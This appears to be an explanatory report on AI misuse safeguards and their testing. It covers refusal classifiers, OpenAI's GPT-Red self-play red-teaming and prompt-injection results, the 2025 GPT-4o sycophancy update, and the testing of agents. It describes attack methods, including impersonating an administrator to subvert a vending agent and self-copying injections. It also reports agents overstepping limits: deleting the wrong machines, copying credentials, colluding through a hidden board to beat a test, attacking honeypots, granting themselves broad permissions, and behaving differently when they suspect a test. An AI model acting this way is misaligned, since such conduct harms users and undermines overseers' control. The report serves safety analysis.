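On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. It apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, citing both its terms of service and the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The revised system card says the safeguard is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

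Secrecy has a practical advantage, because attackers who can see a block know which attempts failed and can adjust the next one. But a hidden block also misleads honest users. A researcher who measured how well Fable 5 could design a training system would have recorded the safeguard's effect as a weakness of the model, and an engineer might have built on a poor answer without knowing a better one was available. Visible fallback avoids both problems, and Anthropic already used it to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the potential harm was at least as serious.

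### Letting some people in

A classifier can't tell a hired tester from a criminal if both send the same request, so the developer needs to know who is asking and what permission they have. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to models with fewer cyber safeguards, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic can also lift the safeguards one area at a time. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the biology classifiers off and the cyber classifiers still on.

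OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Context (2026) describes both companies' cyber programmes as signs of a new industry default, in which people must prove their identity before using the strongest tools. This favours established organisations, because a large bank can easily show that it employs a security team, while an independent researcher who may be just as skilled has less proof to offer.

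Developers can also share the results of a model's capability while restricting access to the model itself. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. Since September, it has run on Mythos 5.1 and been available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, most of whom can't use that model directly.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models at that level for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This helps it find attacks that stretch over many requests. It says that it won't train new models on the data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Even so, some businesses with confidential material may decide they can't use the models.

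### Giving defenders a head start

A dangerous ability can also protect people if defenders get it first. Attackers can't use a software flaw that defenders have already fixed, whichever model the attackers have by then. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is based on this idea, and OpenAI has its own defensive programme, Daybreak.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results up to 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began. By then, roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

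Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told the maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to maintainers and 97 confirmed as fixed.

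Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. And many can't keep up. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies that repair their own software patch flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. A head start therefore helps organisations with paid engineers much more than it helps volunteers, whose code many of those organisations depend on.

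In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. This is a good reason at first, but it weakens as flaws are fixed and the 90-day periods run out. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of findings with other records and reported many discrepancies. The list had received only two bulk updates, so its dates were misleading. VulnCheck still considers AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

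Anthropic has since added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. It says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

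## Using AI attackers to find weak defences and train against them

Classifiers, identity checks and trusted access mostly screen the person using a model. In a prompt injection, that person is innocent and the attacker may never open an account, so much of the protection has to come from the model's own training. Developers expose the model to attacks and reward it for resisting them. This adversarial training requires a very large number of attacks.

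Human red-teamers write good attacks, but not enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply the volume and variety that training needs. A model trained on a small collection of attacks can learn to spot those attacks without learning to ignore strangers' instructions in general. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the same system, warn that such a model stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts their attacks.

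Researchers were using language models to attack other language models by 2022, but these attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this. One model generated attack goals, and OpenAI trained another to achieve them, rewarding it for succeeding and for differing from its own past attempts. The attacker that found the resignation email in Atlas came a year later. It could try an attack on a simulated copy of the browser agent, read the agent's private reasoning, and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI reports that this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had produced only simple failures, such as a single unwanted action.

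### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, attacks many kinds of agent and trains through self-play, against defenders that are learning at the same time. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest published safety training run.

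They built most of the scenarios from ordinary tasks OpenAI already used in training. Partway through a task, the software lets the attacker change something the defender is about to read.

| The defender's task | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|
| Researching a question on the web | The text of one website |
| Handling email or a calendar | The body of an email or the description of an event |
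| Using a customer's own software tools | One tool's output, if it contains outside material |
| Writing code | Selected local files or one tool's output |
| Operating a browser from screenshots | A fixed part of a page, such as an advertisement or a comment |
| Reading search results and documents with pictures | One image, which must still contain the facts the user needs |
| Chatting under fixed rules | One message with less authority than the rules |
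| Chatting near a forbidden subject | The user's side of the conversation |

The chat under fixed rules tests direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The tasks above it in the table test indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives in outside material. In these tasks, the attacker can't touch the user's instructions or other privileged files, because a real outsider usually couldn't either. The last row covers jailbreaks.

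One round of training goes like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It has a limited number of tries.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and judge models check that it kept to the rules, and an attack that broke them earns nothing.
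4. The defender carries on with its task, with the final attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing what the user asked for.
6. The training process updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues found that, given the same number of tries, an attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each one than when it made them all independently. This advantage grew with the number of tries.

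Training the attacker and defender at the same time keeps the task difficult for both. The attacker's success rate falls when the defender learns to resist its current method, then recovers when the attacker finds another. Simple attacks appear early in training and more elaborate ones later. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against an improving attacker were more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

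After this contest, once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. For one evaluation, the team ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since at least GPT-5.3.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red from the public because the company deliberately trained it to do harm. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, so a criminal with access could attack any agent still running on one of those models. Keeping the attacker separate also lets GPT-5.6 learn to resist attacks without learning to invent them. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, said that training a comparable attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do",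 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. But outsiders can find the same weaknesses without GPT-Red. Another research group independently discovered a class of attack that OpenAI presents as one of GPT-Red's main finds.

### What GPT-Red achieved

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a public prompt injection contest from 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%.

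Part of that lead, 84% against 13%, came from being able to test attacks on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and did much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red had the same access and did better still, so its training clearly also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

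OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in the company's office. Andon Labs, which built Vendy, had given it control over prices, stock and orders. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. Vendy is a single, low-stakes system, but the result shows that attacks GPT-Red develops in simulation can work outside it.

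GPT-5.6 resists these attacks much better than its predecessors, though its failure rate depends heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figure for indirect attacks, which OpenAI added to its results in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for a version released in August, gives the score on known attacks.

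| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Known injections through connected apps | 0.0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% |
| One class of direct attack, which worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 | Below 10% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, over 90% of which worked on an older GPT-5 | Below 23% |

The test of known attacks is no longer very informative, because GPT-5.3 Instant already resisted 99.8% of them. The low rate for direct attacks is an improvement, but direct attacks are easier to resist than indirect ones. When a user types a hostile command, the model can tell from the command's position in the conversation that it has less authority than the developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the agent has to read outside material closely enough to use it without obeying the instructions in it.

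Newer models still resist indirect attacks less well than direct ones. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's October tests. The 97.13% figure for indirect injections comes from a research blog's analysis of the system card and would mean that 2.87% of those attacks succeeded.

### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate per attacker

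All these percentages are per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 has an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Number of attempts | At 0.05% per attempt | At 3.77% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |

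At the indirect rate, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% on the 19th attempt. An attacker who puts an injection on a popular web page doesn't need to try again, because each agent that visits the page counts as another attempt.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and you can't tell from an average whether that is true. Suppose GPT-Red writes 2,000 different attacks and the overall success rate is 0.05%. That could mean that each attack works once in 2,000 tries, or that one attack always works and the other 1,999 never do. The second case is much more dangerous, because an attacker could search for the working attack privately, on their own account, and then use it on every agent until the developer repairs the model.

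Real attackers may also do worse than the table suggests. Most are less skilled than GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues note that one of their tests overstates the danger because it leaves out the protections around the model.

A more useful test would report how the attacker's success rate grows with its budget. OpenAI does something like this for jailbreaks in its August system card, which reports a worst-case success rate for the defender. At a high attacker budget, the model must withstand every jailbreak scenario and the grader must make no mistakes, so the results become less stable. OpenAI treats them as "directional rather than definitive".

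The same distinction affects comparisons between models. When OpenAI reran its contest against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's success rate, averaged over attempts, was below 4%. The earlier 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### How adversarial training goes wrong

A defender can learn to resist one attacker well but remain weak against others. To check for this, OpenAI kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, several sets of tasks and the whole field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every attack in a collection people had written for the 2025 contest. That result includes one grading error corrected by a human check.

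These results are good evidence that the training taught GPT-5.6 more than a list of familiar tricks. But the people who wrote the 2025 attacks had never seen GPT-5.6 and couldn't adapt to it, so the results don't show how the model would do against skilled people who study it for weeks. TechRepublic also notes that the results come from OpenAI's own tests, and that independent testing is still needed to show how well they carry over to other applications.

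Attackers can also get stuck on one method. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Defenders that train against such an attacker face the same kind of attack over and over. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single method would beat them all. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

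The evidence for variety within a single scenario is weaker, because it rests on Wallace and colleagues' own reading of the attacks. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), and OpenAI still uses human testers for both. In most of its training on indirect attacks, GPT-Red could change only one tool's output or a small set of files, whereas a real attacker might plant several harmless-looking pieces of an attack in different places.

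The third danger is a model that looks safer because it does less. For example, an agent that refuses to open email can't be attacked through email. OpenAI's reward discourages this because the defender has to finish the user's task as well as resist the attack. The company also tested general abilities and built tests for unnecessary refusals. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures. Ignoring instructions that the user wants the agent to follow deserves its own test. If a user asks a coding agent to install a program "using the steps in the manual", the agent has to follow instructions from a document to do the task.

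### Automated red-teaming outside OpenAI

Few organisations can afford a training run like GPT-Red's. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a cheaper approach from their company, Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming tools. A person explains in ordinary language what to test. An AI agent then chooses from more than 45 known kinds of attack and 450 ways to alter a prompt, runs the attacks and grades the results. The company says this cuts the work from weeks to hours. About 85% of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, and no person wrote any code for them.

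That figure is close to GPT-Red's 84%, but the tests were very different. Dreadnode tested jailbreaks on a different company's model, while OpenAI counted prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. Dreadnode's agent mainly combines known methods, so it suits a company that wants to know whether its product can withstand them. GPT-Red is more likely to find new methods because it learns from its own attempts. Dreadnode's system finds flaws but doesn't fix them.

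Dheekonda and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Phi-3 models remained vulnerable to new techniques after the company put them through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, which is another reason to expect that no repair will be final.

### When to train and when to build a barrier

OpenAI sends only some of its AI attackers' findings to the training team. With Atlas, others led to changes in monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, or the software around the agent. The choice depends on whether the model could have recognised the attack from what it read, and on how much harm one successful attack would do.

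Training suits attacks that a careful reader would recognise. An email ordering someone else's assistant to resign from a job is suspicious in any inbox, so a model can learn a rule that applies everywhere. Vendy, however, had to tell whether a message really came from an administrator, and the text of a good forgery may contain no clue. More training might make Vendy suspicious of such messages, but it would be safer to have ordinary software check the sender's identity before allowing a price change.

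Some flaws are in the software around a model, and retraining the model leaves them in place. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Cross explains that an injection could make the framework run unauthorised code because of how the framework connected the model's output to other tools.

An outside barrier is also necessary when a single successful attack would be very harmful. A failure rate of 3.77% may be tolerable for an agent that summarises web pages, but not for one that can empty a bank account. TechRepublic recommends that software check each of an agent's actions against what its user is allowed to do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations.

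On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red found prompt injections that make an agent copy the attack into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and that the company's published examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of infected agents.

In a simple model, each agent that falls for the injection passes it on to n other agents, and each of those falls for it with probability p. Each success then leads to an average of n × p further successes, so the injection spreads if n × p is above 1. If p is 3.77%, each compromised agent would have to reach at least 27 others for the injection to spread. The real rate for self-copying injections may be very different, but developers can slow the spread by lowering either n or p.

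OpenAI is trying to lower p by making self-copying one of the goals GPT-Red trains on. Outside commentators want companies to lower n as well, by limiting which agents can send messages or write files. If an agent could reach only ten others without a person's approval, p would have to exceed 10% for the injection to keep spreading. That limit would work even against an attack GPT-Red had never found.

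## Preventing harm that nobody intended

A model can do harm even when its user means well and no attacker is involved. It might flatter someone into a bad decision, encourage a delusion over weeks of conversation, or delete the wrong files while trying to finish a task. Identity checks and misuse classifiers do little to prevent this harm, because the user has done nothing wrong. Tests also tend to miss these failures, because some are very rare, some appear only after long use, and some please the users whose approval developers rely on to judge a model.

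### The update that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The sycophancy began in training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including measures of whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

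The update had generally done well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though the company also tested answers about suicide and health. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers who talked to it didn't explicitly report sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off.

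OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but its scores were good and users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval and the test measured that same approval.

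By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. But it gave no before-and-after measurement of sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how well the new tests would catch a similar update.

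### Long conversations with people in distress

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the withdrawal was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it announced that it had worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Undesired responses in real use fell by 65% to 80%, according to dig.watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*.

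A simple way to test such changes is to give the model a prewritten conversation and grade its next reply. This can't show what happens after a mistake. If the model half-agrees with a user's delusion, a real user may reply with a stronger version of it, but the test has already ended. OpenAI therefore also uses simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and it grades every one of the model's replies. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to AI therapy because existing safety benchmarks often miss risks that build up over time. They tested six AI agents on simulated patients with alcohol use disorder whose thoughts and feelings changed during treatment.

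The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies in these conversations. The first four rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The last two come from OpenAI's August tests of ChatGPT at the lowest reasoning setting, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
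| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these failures are far more common here than in ordinary use. But GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 in all three areas, so a newer model isn't always safer. In August, the share of self-harm replies that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. If each reply failed independently at these rates, the chance of getting through a 20-reply conversation without a failure would fall from 51% to 12%.

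OpenAI acknowledged that the August decline in self-harm scores was statistically significant, but it released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with live users. It had also let live results outweigh a warning in April 2025. The evidence was better this time because OpenAI was looking for bad replies, not just signs that users were pleased.

However, a live experiment has to be very large to detect such rare failures. In July, OpenAI used deployment simulation to forecast that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its mental health policy, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. An experiment would need roughly 400,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

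In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as the models they replaced. OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, since a single message may not reveal that someone is in danger. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI trains the model to avoid romantic role-play and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, its lowest result among the six areas in OpenAI's tests for teenagers.

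Outside tests have found similar weak spots. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic tested six leading models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation. *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 16 mental health conditions and found reliable safeguards only for suicide and self-harm. For others, including eating disorders and major depression, failure rates reached as high as 100%. The prompts were deliberate attacks, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users, but the results suggest that developers have protected best against the dangers that get the most attention.

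### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends. The states still have to prove these allegations.

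OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and that its protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, lead the industry. Levy also cites the company's figures that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

An average can hide the users most at risk. If 1% of teenage users spent five hours a day with ChatGPT and the other 99% spent 12 minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes. Some people can also be seriously harmed even when the failure rate is low. At a failure rate of 0.02%, about 200 of every million replies would break OpenAI's mental health policy. That figure doesn't show how many people were hurt, if any, or whether the policy was strict enough.

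The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI did publish the decline in its August self-harm scores, which counts in its favour, but in a technical document that few parents are likely to read.

The suits cover alleged "cyberhacking agents" as well as conversations, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models share human values.

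### Agents that exceed their task

An OpenAI employee gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, identified by name. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without the user's authorisation to keep a job running.

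OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible. Users want an agent to persist when a task is hard, so they may reward the same trait that leads it to overstep. They may also never notice how the agent completed the task.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a much larger case. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult hacking test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them made contact through a hidden message board. They shared over 70,000 messages and files there and formed a hierarchy while looking for ways to beat the test. About 700 agents later joined the attack.

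METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes, so their findings are better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The incident also shows a limit of testing agents one at a time, because a lone agent has no others to organise.

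### Turning the incident into a test

OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been working on, and added a honeypot. This was a decoy target outside the assigned task. The agent could get the answer by attacking the decoy, which was difficult but easier than the real task. A well-behaved agent would leave the decoy alone, however often it failed at the real task.

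In OpenAI's first published results, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. When OpenAI repeated the test with slight updates, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of runs, succeeded in 53.0%, and solved the real task in 0.3%. Astra again did not attack the decoy, and it solved the real task in 1.3% of runs.

This is a large improvement. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test or reproduce the incident. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so Astra seems to have applied that training to a new situation. A second test used a simulated message board that urged agents to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though the newer GPT-6 Sol still followed them in 11%.

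The honeypot result covers only two planted services in unusually hard hacking exercises, so it can't show that Astra would respect every limit. In the AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets when the rules didn't mention the internet. In another OpenAI test, it tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those situations were low-stakes, but Astra hadn't learned to stop at every barrier.

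Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. During the honeypot runs, it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

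The 56% figure also does not predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would do this for a customer, because OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards. Based on later testing, the company believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, OpenAI already had an effective protection but had not applied it to its own evaluation. It has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations.

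### Choosing a repair

Developers can retrain an agent or make it ask before taking important actions. OpenAI tested both approaches in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need a user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
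|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy reduced unauthorised transactions, such as unapproved purchases, almost as much as moving to Astra did. Developers can change a policy much faster than they can train a new model, so it is a good first repair. But the policy did not reduce Astra's disclosures of private data. One likely reason is that an agent asks first only when it recognises that an action needs permission. It can easily see that a purchase involves money, but it is more likely to overlook a private detail in a long report.

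Test difficulty matters here too. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on a test of whether it asked before making financial transactions, but in the more confusing workplaces it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time, even with a confirmation policy in place. Asking more often is only a partial solution, because users who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

Narrower permissions limit the harm an agent can do even when it fails to ask for approval. An agent that can't reach a company's payment system can't make an unapproved purchase. However, a person or separate software, rather than the agent, needs to set those permissions. In one simulated coding task, a user asked Astra to create a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission in its connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval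 for individual actions.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes that the other repairs miss. If an agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the user can get them back. Developers can then require confirmation only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or private data. Developers can also reverse an update by restoring the old model, which was the right repair for GPT-4o because several changes had combined to cause the problem. But this also removed the update's improvements and couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

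### Dots and the risks of long-running work

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, combine several of these repairs. Each Dot is an always-on agent, powered by Astra, with its own cloud computer and browser. It can handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message or Slack. OpenAI put the confirmation policy in a stricter place in the Dots' instructions, and a second model, Auto-review, checks certain actions and can block them.

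On a harder version of the workplace tests, Dots had a severe failure in 0.84% of cases. OpenAI also changed the rules partway through some tasks. Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the user's permissions explicitly changed. The other four involved some ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do.

Dots overstepped more often in longer sequences of work. OpenAI gave Dots an initial task, several related ones and a final task, often changing what was allowed without saying so. With five tasks in between, Dots moderately overstepped in 8.6% of runs, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, the rate was 19.7%. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from a total of seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as work accumulates,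 though these tests are preliminary. OpenAI saw no severe violations in them.

Auto-review also did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, so the second model is weaker in some of the same situations as the agent. Users can help by restating the limits whenever a task changes, but this means they have to keep supervising the agent, which reduces its main appeal of working without them.

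## Testing whether safeguards hold

Every safeguard described so far can fail, and developers test for four kinds of failure. A safeguard may miss part of the harmful domain, let a determined attacker through, block legitimate work, or stop working after the developer changes the model or the product around it.

| What testers ask | How they find out | Why a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
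| Does the safeguard cover the whole harmful domain? | Run it on examples from every forbidden category | The examples include only the harms its designers listed |
| Does it resist determined attack? | Have skilled people and AI attackers try to get past it | Real attackers may be more patient, or try something new |
| Does it leave legitimate work alone? | Run it on ordinary traffic and on specialists' requests | A low average can hide constant blocks for one profession |
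| Does it still work after a change? | Repeat the tests on the new version and add recent attacks | The developer may have trained the safeguard on the old attacks |

A safeguard can stop attacks and still block too many harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 prototype classifier withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. It blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Retesting only the Amazon technique would not have revealed the increase in false positives.

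### A plan for the tests

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a five-step plan for testing safeguards against misuse, which it summarises in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The requirement should name the attackers, since a filter that stops a curious student may not stop a criminal group.
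2. It describes the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. It plans when to test again, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
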